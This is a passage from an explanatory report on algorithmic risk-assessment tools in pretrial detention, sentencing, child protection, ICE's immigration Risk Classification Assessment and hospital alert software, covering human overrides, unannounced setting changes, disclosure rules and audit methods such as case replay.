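Staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. They could still see the family's full records, so they may have formed their own view and given the score limited weight, which would produce the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that these staff had learned the job before the tool arrived. New recruits who had always worked with a score might have done worse.

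The design of the screen may have mattered too, because it displayed only a score, without the inputs behind it. Showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but staff might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. The hotline data can't answer this question, which also arises for a language model that writes out reasons for its advice.

A score counted as wrong here if it differed from what the model would have calculated with correct inputs, whether or not it predicted what happened to the child. The findings therefore show that staff could compensate for bad data, but not that they could outperform the model when it was working properly. Angelova and colleagues note in a 2022 version of their paper that this kind of study can't measure how much discretion improves or reduces accuracy.

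### Aims the tool does not score

So far, we have evaluated overrides by whether they prevent misconduct, but a judge may have other legitimate aims that the tool doesn't measure. An override that looks like a bad prediction may be a good decision because it serves one of those aims. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem.

This argument is strong in sentencing, where judges can weigh blame and deterrence as well as risk. A 19-year-old may get a high risk score because young people reoffend more, while a judge sees youth as a reason for mercy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores influenced sentences in Virginia, with higher scores leading to longer terms. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a later version of the study found that judges departed from the tool toward leniency, based partly on defendants' age,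 employment and marital status. It also found that they departed from the tool based on race, giving Black defendants longer sentences.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. The overrides therefore worked against the legislature's aim of keeping low-risk people out of prison, but they helped a little in preventing crime. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it may miss some of what the judges knew.

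The argument applies less in pretrial cases, because the law in many places allows judges to consider only flight risk and danger. The remaining claim is that people deserve a decision about their own case, whereas a score describes how a group of similar people behaved. Someone who missed court once because they were in hospital gets the same points as someone who ran away, and only a person who can listen to an explanation can tell them apart.

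That is a good reason to let judges depart from a tool, if they listen. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the paperwork before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, the defendant appeared by video from jail, and the judge typically asked no questions. The judges were free to override the tool, but defendants had almost no chance to give them a reason to do so.

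### Where discretion has helped

Dane County, Wisconsin, is the clearest case of a court doing better than its tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioners' own decisions with what the PSA would have recommended. The PSA's recommendations had a higher overall error rate and more false alarms, meaning cash bail for people who would not have been arrested again. Because most of the commissioners' overrides were lenient, many spared people unnecessary bail.

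Dane County's results were the opposite of the mid-Atlantic city's, possibly because its commissioners had more information about each case and its tool was weaker. Allegheny County's hotline staff also had a faulty tool and access to better information.

Studies from other fields loosely fit this pattern. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and other research in which most of the times doctors departed from a guideline on heart patients, they had no measurable justification. Radiologists given an AI system's predictions didn't become more accurate on average unless they also received background information about the patient.

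The evidence suggests that overrides help when people know something relevant that the tool lacks and have time to use it. They do harm when people react to vivid but uninformative details, or give extra weight to facts that the score already counts. This pattern comes from a handful of places and remains untested, because no study has varied the information or the time that judges get while holding the tool fixed.

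The evidence also makes a simple policy on overrides hard to defend. Forcing every judge in the mid-Atlantic city to follow the tool would probably have reduced misconduct, but it would also have blocked the overrides of judges who improved on it. Removing discretion only from judges who did worse than the tool would avoid that problem, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

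Angelova and colleagues suggest training instead, including regular feedback about released defendants who went on to miss court or commit crimes. That feedback alone could make things worse, because judges would learn only about their lenient mistakes, and judges in that city already overreacted to bad news about a single defendant. Fairer feedback would also show how often people like those they detain return to court when other judges release them.

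## What can outsiders find out about settings and overrides?

Outsiders learned the details of each major change to ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) at least a year after ICE made it, usually because someone had sued.

| Change to the RCA | When ICE made it | When outsiders got the details | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher severity for some offences, lower public safety cut-offs | January 2014 | May 2018 | Public-records lawsuit by researchers |
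| Date of entry scored as flight risk, bond recommendation removed | February 2015 | May 2018 | The same lawsuit |
| Release recommendation removed | June 2017 | June 2018 | Reuters report |
| 14 flight-risk points for almost everyone who had entered illegally | June 2017 | By December 2020 | Evidence in a class action |

Most of the rules that now govern such tools would not have revealed these changes any sooner.

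### How researchers got the RCA's rules

Robert Koulish and his colleague Mark Noferi filed the first requests under the Freedom of Information Act in 2011, asking for results from the two pilot offices. Between September 2013 and June 2014, ICE sent them 505 printouts, all from Baltimore. Each was a page or two long and showed the results of one person's assessment, but not the method used to produce them.

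In autumn 2014 Koulish, Kate Evans and three colleagues sent five more specific requests. Two asked for the scoring rules and the rules on mandatory detention. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replied that it had "no records responsive" to either. By then the tool had been running nationwide for almost two years, and ICE's director had told Congress that it would "improve transparency and uniformity". Evans and Koulish appealed, listing by name and date RCA documents that they already knew existed.

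The appeals forced DHS to search again but did not produce the scoring rules. In February 2016 the researchers sued in federal court in Minnesota, where a commercial law firm represented them for free. The researchers wanted to avoid delay or renegotiation under new officials, so the two sides signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office. The researchers then had to challenge ICE's compliance several times before the last files arrived in May 2018.

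ICE released more than 1,700 pages of rules, memos and training material, and spreadsheets of the scores and how they had changed. It also released summary results for 1.4 million assessments and full details for 2,500. Evans and Koulish have posted their original requests and the settlement with the RCA files, so other researchers can reuse the wording.

When a public-records request doesn't turn up a document, the requester usually can't tell whether it never existed or the agency withheld it. The settlement also removed that doubt for guidance to supervisors on overrides, through the government's certification. If the files contain no rule about overrides, ICE presumably never wrote one down.

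### What the files left out

The files contained no evidence for the choice of factors and points, and they did not cover the June 2017 version or anything later. Fewer than 1 in 500 of the assessments included every factor. For the rest, outsiders can see what the tool recommended but can't recalculate the scores to check whether the software applied the rules correctly.

Researchers also had trouble following one person through ICE's records. ICE treats the number it uses to identify each person as private, and without it nobody outside the agency could match a risk assessment to that person's later release or deportation. *Resounding Victory in a Data Case Against ICE* (Creighton, 2023) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran into this problem after requesting data that included risk assessments. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that ICE must substitute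 a different code so that the public can use the records in the same way as the agency, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2023).

That ruling could make the tool easier to validate, because a validation study has to match each person's score with what they did afterwards. But the ruling doesn't require ICE to publish the settings that produced the score.

### Why bond hearings did not reveal the changes

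ICE officers print a summary of each assessment and put it in the person's immigration file. According to Evans and Koulish, as of 2020 the detainee did not get a copy, and ICE generally blacked out the summary when people requested their own files. Neither the immigration judge nor the detainee's lawyer saw it at a bond hearing. The lawyer therefore couldn't challenge a "high" flight-risk rating or correct a wrong fact behind it, and ICE's lawyers never had to defend the scoring.

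This secrecy helped hide the RCA's mistake of treating protection-order violations as grounds for mandatory detention. ICE told the people affected, in its paperwork, that they were not eligible for a hearing, so they could get the mistake corrected only by insisting on one. A judge who agreed with them would have seen one wrong decision but not the programming error behind it.

Giving every detainee the printout would have helped with errors like these, but it would not have exposed a change in settings. For example, the public safety level of the woman with a single cocaine conviction rose from low to medium in January 2014. She could have used her printout to check that ICE had recorded her conviction correctly. But to discover that the same conviction had counted as low risk a month earlier, she would have needed the old rules or a 2013 printout for someone like her. Someone has to compare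 cases from before and after a change in settings to see it, and a bond hearing deals with only one person.

### The lawsuit that revealed another change

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) got the records for such a comparison. After Reuters reported that the RCA no longer recommended release, the group sent ICE its own request in July 2018, which is attached to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2018). The group asked for the weight of every answer and all records of changes since January 2016. For each decision in the New York and Buffalo offices, it also asked for the scores, the recommendation, and whether the officer and supervisor had agreed. It also requested a code identifying each supervisor, which would let researchers see whether a few people made most of the overrides.

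By December ICE had sent almost nothing, and the NYCLU sued. The data the group eventually received led to the 2020 class action against the alleged no-release policy at ICE's New York office, according to the NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*.

ICE mainly argued that no such policy existed and that its officers used their discretion in every case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the policy probably did exist, relying heavily on the detention statistics. In March 2020 he barred the office from using any practice "more stringent or more onerous" than those in place before 6 June 2017.

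ICE asked the judge to prohibit it only from denying release "as a blanket matter" without individual decisions. He declined, calling that wording "useless". His objection applies to any tool with adjustable settings, because an office can assess each person separately and still detain nearly everyone if the settings are strict enough. If an order refers to practices before a certain date, the court can compare current practices with those earlier ones.

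The plaintiffs' lawyers then obtained ICE's current scoring rules and described them in NYCLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (2020). Until June 2017, people who had entered the country illegally scored 14 flight-risk points if they arrived after the start of 2014, 0 if they arrived earlier, and 1 if the date was unknown. The new rules appear to give all three groups 14 points.

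Suppose a man crossed the border in 2005 and has lived for years with his American wife. In the spring of 2017 his family ties and stable address would have brought his score to −3, a low flight risk. That summer he would have scored 11, a high flight risk, although nothing about him had changed. (The NYCLU puts the start of the high range at 10 points, while Evans and Koulish put it at 9 in the 2015 version. Either ICE moved that cut-off too or one of the accounts is a point out.)

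The New York office released far fewer people rated low-risk after June 2017. The scoring change made a low rating harder to get, so it is unlikely that releases fell because ICE had begun to rate riskier people as low.

The lawyers also obtained an email of 6 June 2017 in which ICE announced the new version to its field offices. ICE told them that all the tool's recommendations would "now be compliant" with President Trump's executive orders on immigration. So the email, as well as the new software, may have contributed to the sudden fall in releases that Hausman measured that month.

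The memorandum is one side's argument, but it draws on ICE's own documents and on sworn testimony from an official in the New York office. She testified that the office was still using the altered tool more than seven months after the injunction and had not tried to identify which practices had become stricter. "We didn't change any practices," she said. "We only added the worksheet." Officers used the worksheet to record the reasons for each decision, but ICE had not assigned anyone to review the completed worksheets.

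### What ICE agreed to disclose

The parties settled in March 2022. The *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022) required the New York office to send the plaintiffs' lawyers a spreadsheet every three months for three years. For each person covered, it listed the risk scores, the recommendation, whether the officer and the supervisor agreed with it, and the final decision. The office also had to send the worksheets every month. Together, the spreadsheets and worksheets are a nearly complete record of overrides, but only for one office, and a protective order restricts what the lawyers can do with them.

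The settlement gave the lawyers much less information about settings. It left ICE free to change the RCA, and ICE had to notify the lawyers only if one of the listed data fields disappeared. If ICE lowered a cut-off, the lawyers might notice that the RCA was rating more people high risk, but ICE did not have to tell them why.

The settlement also required ICE to remind its New York officers that they could still release people, because the RCA "may not recommend solely 'Release'". So the "Release" recommendation that ICE removed under Trump in June 2017 was still missing in the second year of the Biden administration.

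Otherwise, the settlement resembled the wording Hellerstein had rejected in 2020. The office never admitted to having a no-release policy, but it promised to decide each case individually and make no "blanket" refusals. Newsday reported that between the settlement and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%. Hellerstein cited these figures in mid-2025 when he ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. The reports had made the problem visible, although the three years they were meant to cover had already ended.

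The judge ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. He also extended the monitoring by one day for every day ICE fails to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. But the settlement covers only people whom the law allows ICE to release. If the Supreme Court accepts ICE's claim that detention is mandatory for anyone who entered illegally, many people will fall outside the settlement and no longer appear in the reports.

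### Would current rules reveal a changed cut-off?

Lawsuits are slow and depend on someone already suspecting a problem. A law could instead require every operator to record, justify or publish changes and overrides. The table compares what the New York settlement required with three sets of general rules.

| | Record of a changed cut-off | Record of an override | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
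| New York settlement | Not required | Required | The plaintiffs' lawyers |
| EU AI Act | Required from the provider if the change is relevant | Not explicitly required | Mostly regulators |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Not explicitly required | Not required | The public sees a short inventory entry |
| Idaho's pretrial law | Not explicitly required, but records of how the tool is used are open | Not required | Anyone |

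### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed requirements. Its high-risk category includes many systems that estimate a person's risk of offending or the risk a migrant poses. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will apply those duties to a detention tool.

The Act might not cover a European version of the RCA at all. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and ICE seems to have written the RCA's points by hand. The PSA is harder to classify because its developers derived its points from case records. The Act would much more clearly cover a machine-learned risk score.

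Article 12 requires covered systems to be able to log events automatically. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and help monitor how the system operates. But the Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. The logging rules don't mention cut-offs or overrides. A log could record the score and the recommendation while the official's decision is stored in a different database.

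Providers, which develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, which use it, must keep these logs for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Six months would have been too short in the RCA's case, because Evans and Koulish sent their requests nine months after the January 2014 revision. By then, an agency that kept logs for only six months could have deleted every log from the previous version.

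The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including the reasons for key design choices and a description of relevant changes. This is the Act's best protection against an unannounced change to the cut-off, because the provider has to record it. Regulators can demand the documentation, but the public has no general right to see it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people supervising a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and that they be made aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose supervisors with the training and authority to override the system. ICE supervisors had that authority too. The Act doesn't require anyone to count or explain overrides, so a regulator could confirm that officials are able to reject a recommendation without learning whether they ever do.

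A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on all the provider's duties. Whether moving a cut-off counts as one depends largely on what the original provider planned for. If the provider had assessed the system with an adjustable cut-off, a move within the assessed range would probably not be a substantial modification, even if it tripled the number of people recommended for detention. Removing "release" from the possible outputs would be easier to challenge as a substantial modification, because it arguably changes the system's purpose.

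Article 25 would matter less for an agency that builds its own tool, as ICE did, because that agency is already the provider. The agency would need a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for most systems of this kind the provider does the assessment itself.

Deployers must generally tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, although different rules apply in law enforcement. Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets affected people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Someone in detention might learn that a high flight-risk score counted against them, but the explanation need not mention that the same facts previously produced a low score. The EU's register of high-risk systems will not help much either, because entries for law enforcement and migration go into a section closed to the public.

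### US federal agencies

In the United States, the White House budget office sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its current memo, M-25-21 of April 2025, applies extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, train staff and monitor the results. The monitoring should be able to detect changes made after deployment, but the memo includes no instruction to publish those changes or to report how often staff override the output.

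Like the EU's Act, the memo excludes systems that run only on rules written by people, so the RCA probably falls outside it. Outsiders have found the RCA hard to classify. Tech Policy Press's *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security* calls it "seemingly" AI-powered and says it hosts another ICE tool, the Hurricane Score.

Since 2019, ICE has used a machine-learned score, the Hurricane Score, to estimate the risk that a person it has released under supervision will abscond. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and officers can consider the score when they decide whether to tighten or relax someone's supervision. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists the Hurricane Score as high-impact.

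The entry describes the training data and the type of model but doesn't give the cut-offs between the five scores. If ICE lowered the estimated risk needed for a 5, more people would get the highest score, and the entry could stay the same.

The Hurricane Score comes without a recommendation, so nobody can tell from the records whether an officer followed it or ignored it, and overrides can't be counted. Fortune (2024) reported that Hysen, a DHS official, wrote that the score does not make decisions and only informs the people who do.

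An officer's decision can also affect the next score. The model took into account how closely ICE was already monitoring a person, as Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, points out. An officer who put someone under stricter monitoring could therefore raise that person's score, and the higher score would then seem to justify the stricter monitoring. (Mackler describes the Hurricane Score as a tool ICE "previously used", so the agency may have dropped it since DHS compiled the inventory.)

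DHS reports that ICE tested the model and monitors it, and that the department's own chief AI officer did the independent review. People can't appeal. DHS attributes this to "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" but doesn't specify which of the three applies.

The inventory also leaves tools out. According to Mackler, government records from another public-records lawsuit show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. DHS decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to list.

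The department also has a lot of say over which tools get the extra safeguards. In 2024, under the previous memo, DHS had to state whether each use could affect people's rights or safety. Just Security found that it classed some uses as not affecting rights because a person reviewed the output. FedScoop reported that, in the inventory published in January 2026, DHS often used a similar exemption for tools that the rules presume to be high-impact.

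Human review is a weak reason for an exemption. ICE supervisors in New York reviewed every RCA recommendation and still detained nearly everyone. An agency that wants to rely on review as a safeguard should have to show how often reviewers disagree with the tool, and in which direction.

### State laws on pretrial tools

Idaho's law is much shorter and would reveal more. Since 2019, it has let anyone inspect the records used to build and validate a pretrial risk tool, as well as the written policies on how courts use it. Defendants can see all the calculations behind their own scores, and neither the developer nor the court can withhold the records in a lawsuit by calling them trade secrets.

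The law defines a risk tool broadly enough to include simple points systems and expressly covers recommendations based on a grid. It therefore applies to the decision matrix as well as the score, and avoids the uncertainty over what counts as AI. If such a law had applied to ICE, the researchers could have asked for the RCA's rules in 2014 without first proving that the rules existed.

However, Idaho doesn't require courts to announce a change. A defence lawyer can check whether the cut-offs have changed by comparing the old and new policies, but only if the lawyer thinks to ask for them and the court has kept the old one.

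California puts more of the work on the agencies, which must publish each item a pretrial tool scores and its weight, and validate the tool at least every three years. An outsider who saves the published tables can spot a change in the weights without filing a request. Validation offers less protection, because a local court could rewrite its matrix several times between studies.

Neither law would have settled the dispute over how often judges follow these tools. Idaho's law covers the tool and doesn't require judges to explain why they rejected a recommendation. A lawyer there could work out exactly what the tool recommended for a client and still not know whether the judge usually ignores its recommendations.

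## Which checks can still reveal that a tool has lost its purpose?

A check can reveal a change only if the change affects the records that the check uses. For example, a study of risk scores can't show that an agency has removed an option from the tool's list of recommendations. The table compares nine checks, and the last column shows whether anyone has made each check work on a tool in everyday use.

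| Check | Record it needs | What it can catch | What it misses | Has it worked in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation | Scores, and what released people later did | New factors or points that worsen the ranking | Changes to the matrix or the outputs, and usually to cut-offs | Not for a change of settings |
| Human review of each case | The full file, and time to read it | A wrong score for one person | A change that affects everyone alike | Partly, at a child-welfare hotline |
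| Written reasons for overrides | A reason for each override | Faults that annoy staff | Changes that staff like, and cases with no recommendation | Yes, for hospital alerts |
| Override rates by direction and group | Every recommendation and final decision | Staff and tool moving apart | A tool changed to match its staff | Yes, at ICE's New York office in early 2017 |
| Dated archive of settings | Every version, with its dates | What changed, and when | The effect of the change | Yes, for hospital alerts and the RCA |
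| Mix of recommendations | Daily counts of each output | Sudden shifts | Slow drift, and the cause of a shift | Yes, for hospital alerts |
| Case replay (running archived settings on new cases) | The archive and complete inputs | How many recommendations the new settings changed | Altered inputs, and the effect on decisions | Only in related forms |
| Before-and-after study | Dated decisions from around the change | A sudden effect on decisions | Gradual effects, and other events on the same date | Yes, for ICE in June 2017 |
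| Outcome study | What later happened to people, ideally with random assignment | Whether the tool achieves its aim | Settings changed after the study | Yes, in child protection |

### Checks on the model and its users

Model validation can catch a change in how a tool assigns points if the change makes it rank people less accurately. But accuracy varies so widely between studies that a modest decline would be hard to spot. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools in which AUC values ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82.

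A validation study could also catch a lower cut-off if it reported results for each risk level. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 defendants, 33% of those detained would have missed court if the cut-off was a score of 5, compared with 22% if it was 3. However, researchers could see that difference only if courts released many of these people.

A human reviewer compares one person's score with that person's file. Allegheny County's hotline staff did this well when a technical fault made some scores too low. But a reviewer can't easily notice a change of settings this way, because the file doesn't show what the tool would have recommended under the old settings.

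Doctors' written reasons for overriding alerts have exposed many faults in hospital alert software. The software shows an alert if, say, a patient is due for a test, and the doctor can dismiss it and type a reason. For *Cranky comments*, researchers at the hospital group Partners HealthCare searched these reasons for signs of broken alerts, partly with a list of irritable words. They found faults in 26% of the active rules in their system, and they call this a lower bound.

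Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports that the idea came from a student researcher who happened to be reading overrides. The same team had earlier collected 68 cases of faulty alerts from US institutions. User complaints were the most common way of finding them, while override reasons had revealed only five.

Reviewing the reasons for overrides depends on staff recording useful ones. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. When they typed their own reasons, 68% of the entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

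In detention, the people who use a tool are also less likely to complain about it. A doctor who has to put up with bad alerts has reason to report them, but a supervisor who wants to detain someone has no reason to complain about a tool that recommends detention.

Override rates can give a warning if the agency splits them by direction. The rate at ICE's New York office rose in the spring of 2017 and fell once ICE removed the release recommendation. A sudden fall is therefore a reason to check whether the settings have changed.

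Splitting the override rate by race or office can also show whom overrides harm, though not why. A high rate doesn't always mean the advice is wrong. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert telling hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. The alert was badly timed because it appeared when doctors opened that step before the pharmacists had finished their part.

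### A hospital rule that failed for 850 days

The best demonstration of monitoring and archives comes from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts appeared per day over several years. One graph immediately stood out. It showed that an alert reminding doctors to test two-year-olds for lead had faded out in 2009 and come back in 2011. Similar alerts for children of other ages had kept working.

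Finding the cause took much longer. Staff were supposed to log every edit to a rule, but the manual log showed no change to this one since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, which few people knew about. It showed that someone had edited the rule, but a logging fault made it impossible to tell what had changed or exactly when.

The researchers then restored backup tapes from a month before and a month after the failure began. Comparing them showed that someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should count. The software treated these conditions as never met, so the alert never appeared. Wright and colleagues estimate that it failed to appear about 177,000 times in 850 days, although one child could account for several of those.

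The graphs showed that something had changed, but the tapes were needed to identify the change. Neither record would have been enough alone, and the hospital had kept the tapes for a different purpose.

Slow changes are harder to see on a graph. In November 2009 the hospital changed its internal code for the heart drug amiodarone, but nobody updated the rule that reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking it. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the reminders declined gradually as new patients with the new code replaced those patients. One of the researchers discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, when the reminder did not appear during a demonstration.

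Users noticed at once when a software upgrade produced too many alerts, including some that suggested mammograms for a two-month-old boy, but missing alerts went unnoticed for years. A missing release recommendation is similarly hard to notice, because a supervisor looking at one case can't tell that the software no longer recommends release for anyone.

A daily count of the RCA's outputs would have shown bond recommendations stopping in February 2015 and release recommendations stopping in June 2017. It would not have shown whether a gradual rise in detention recommendations came from new settings or from a different mix of arrests.

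### Replaying cases under the old settings

Case replay can distinguish between those two explanations. An auditor runs this year's cases through the tool with last year's settings and compares the results with what the tool originally recommended.

In an invented audit, an agency assesses 1,000 people a year and introduces new settings at the start of year 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
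| Old settings recommend detention | 400 | 450 (replayed) |
| New settings recommend detention | Not yet in use | 700 |
| People detained | 450 | 720 |

Detentions rose by 270, which the auditor can divide into three parts:

| Source of the rise | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | 450 − 400 | +50 |
| Settings | 700 − 450 | +250 |
| Net overrides | (720 − 700) − (450 − 400) | −30 |
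| Total | 720 − 450 | +270 |

Under the old settings, the tool would have recommended detention for 50 more people in year 2 than in year 1, so the cases had become somewhat riskier by its original standard. The new settings added another 250 recommendations to detain. Overrides reduced the overall increase in detentions by 30, because staff detained 50 more people than the tool recommended in year 1 and 20 more than it recommended in year 2.

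The override figure alone would look reassuring, because the staff and the tool had moved closer together. The replay shows that the tool became much harsher over the same period. The auditor should also count harsher and more lenient overrides separately, since a net figure of 20 could come from 120 harsher overrides and 100 lenient ones.

This division depends on whether the auditor changes the settings or the cases first, which is an arbitrary choice. The auditor could instead run the tool with the new settings on the year 1 cases. If it recommended detention for 640 people, the settings would account for 240 of the rise (640 − 400) and the case mix for 60 (700 − 640). Reporting both results would show how much the order affects the division.

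An auditor should also count each output separately. If new settings moved 100 people from "release" to "supervisor to determine", the number recommended for detention would stay the same, so the table above would show no effect.

### Why the replay does not prove cause

The figure of 250 counts changed recommendations, not people who would otherwise have gone free. Suppose headquarters had also ordered a crackdown, and staff would have detained 720 people in year 2 whatever the tool recommended. Keeping the old settings would then have prevented no detentions, because staff would have detained 270 more people than the tool recommended instead of 20 more. The calculation would still attribute 250 detentions to the change in settings.

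ICE's New York office may have been close to this, since its supervisors detained nearly all of the lowest-risk people even when the RCA gave no recommendation.

The settings could also have had a larger effect than the replay suggests. If officers arrested more people because they expected the tool to support detention, some of the 50 attributed to case mix would be due to the settings.

Altered inputs are a more serious problem, because a replay uses the facts as staff recorded them. Suppose that in year 2 officers start recording "no stable address" for anyone who can't produce a lease. This raises the number of people who would be detained under the old settings from 450 to 550, while the other figures stay the same. The auditor would attribute 150 of the rise to case mix and only 150 to settings, although 100 of the case-mix share would come from the change in record-keeping rather than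 from riskier people.

Someone who wanted to hide a harsher policy could therefore leave the settings alone and change the instructions for filling in the form. Mistakes in filling it in can also change scores while the settings stay the same. Faddoul and colleagues mention a man in San Francisco whom the PSA rated low risk because of a manual data-entry error, and who was accused of murder after his release. Replaying his case would have produced the same low score. To catch such problems, an auditor has to compare a random sample of inputs with the original documents.

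Missing inputs can make a replay impossible. In 2015 ICE stopped counting whether a person had a lawyer or a work permit. If officers also stopped recording these facts, nobody could run later cases through the 2014 settings.

Parts of the method have worked in practice. The studies of San Francisco's booking charges and Allegheny County's faulty scores both recalculated a tool's outputs for past cases. They changed the inputs and kept the rules fixed, whereas an audit of settings would do the reverse.

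### Effects on decisions and on people

A before-and-after study, such as Hausman's comparison of ICE decisions on either side of June 2017, can give better evidence of what caused a change. In the invented audit, a jump in detentions in the week the new settings began would be much stronger evidence than the yearly totals. The auditor would need the exact date the settings changed, which is another reason to keep a dated archive. But any announcement made the same week could also have caused part of the jump.

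An agency could separate them by keeping the old settings for a random half of cases for a few months. Dane County's trial of the PSA divided cases similarly. Some people would get a harsher recommendation by chance, but without the trial everyone would get one.

None of this shows whether the tool is achieving its aim. Researchers have to find out what happened to people afterwards. Grimon and Mills (2025) did so in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Teams of social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of going into foster care.

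Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases were handled by teams with access to the score. The teams investigated the same share of families with or without the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it. Someone checking only whether staff followed the score would probably have concluded that it made no difference. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score helped them focus on other information, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

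The researchers measured harm through hospital records, which exist whether or not a social worker visited the family. This largely avoids the selective labels problem. Detention studies have no equivalent measure for missed court dates, because a person in custody can't miss one voluntarily.

An outcome study can also suggest that a tool's settings are too strict. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, which uses data from the first year of Dane County's trial, concludes that the PSA's recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless the county gives very high weight to preventing a new crime or a missed court date. That weight is a value judgment, but stating it openly lets people debate it.

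These studies are slow, though. Dane County's trial began in 2017, and its final report appeared in 2024. If a county rewrites its matrix in the meantime, the results describe a tool it no longer uses.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments rely on human review rather than these studies. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that staff could use their own judgment, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

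Green argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect of them. They often defer to automated advice, even after training, and when they depart from it, they tend to make decisions worse. Explanations can make them more likely to accept bad advice. The task is also odd, since agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

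Green also argues that requiring human review that doesn't work can do harm by making a flawed tool seem safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no use if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

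Human review also shifts blame onto the people who use the tool. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the officers who used it.

ICE's defence of the RCA, that staff could override it, followed the same pattern.

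Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting a tool for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable. It would also need evidence from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who would use the tool, that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the case before the agency could start using the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this kind of approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

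Approval before adoption would not by itself have stopped ICE from removing the release recommendation, because ICE did so more than four years after the national rollout. Green also wants agencies to monitor oversight after adoption, for instance by tracking overrides. But tracking overrides could have made the RCA look better in June 2017.

Another part of Green's proposal would help more. State and federal agencies would follow the "notice-and-comment" procedure for regulations, publishing a draft and answering the public's comments. US agencies must do this when they modify a rule as well as when they create one. If a new cut-off or a missing output counted as a modification, ICE would have had to announce and defend the change in advance.

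Green's advice that agencies should improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent overrides also has a weakness. An agency can reduce overrides by making the tool copy its staff, as ICE partly did with the RCA.

The strongest reply to Green's first argument is the child-protection trial. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers with the score protected children better and treated groups more fairly than the algorithm alone would have. They couldn't test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide by itself would have been illegal and impractical. The conditions were also unusually good, since staff worked in teams of about five, had information that the algorithm lacked, and knew what the score was based on.

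*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes a middle position, examining how the system's design, the person in charge and their working conditions affect whether oversight works. This approach fits the evidence better than a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. But much of Green's criticism still applies, because most of the policies he examined don't require anyone to check whether the conditions for effective oversight exist. The child-protection trial is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce.

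Public approval can also give false reassurance. If a city council approves a tool after reading a good validation study, its approval may make later criticism harder, even if the agency has since changed the settings. To prevent this, approval would need to apply only to a particular version and end when the tool changes significantly.

### Language-model aids

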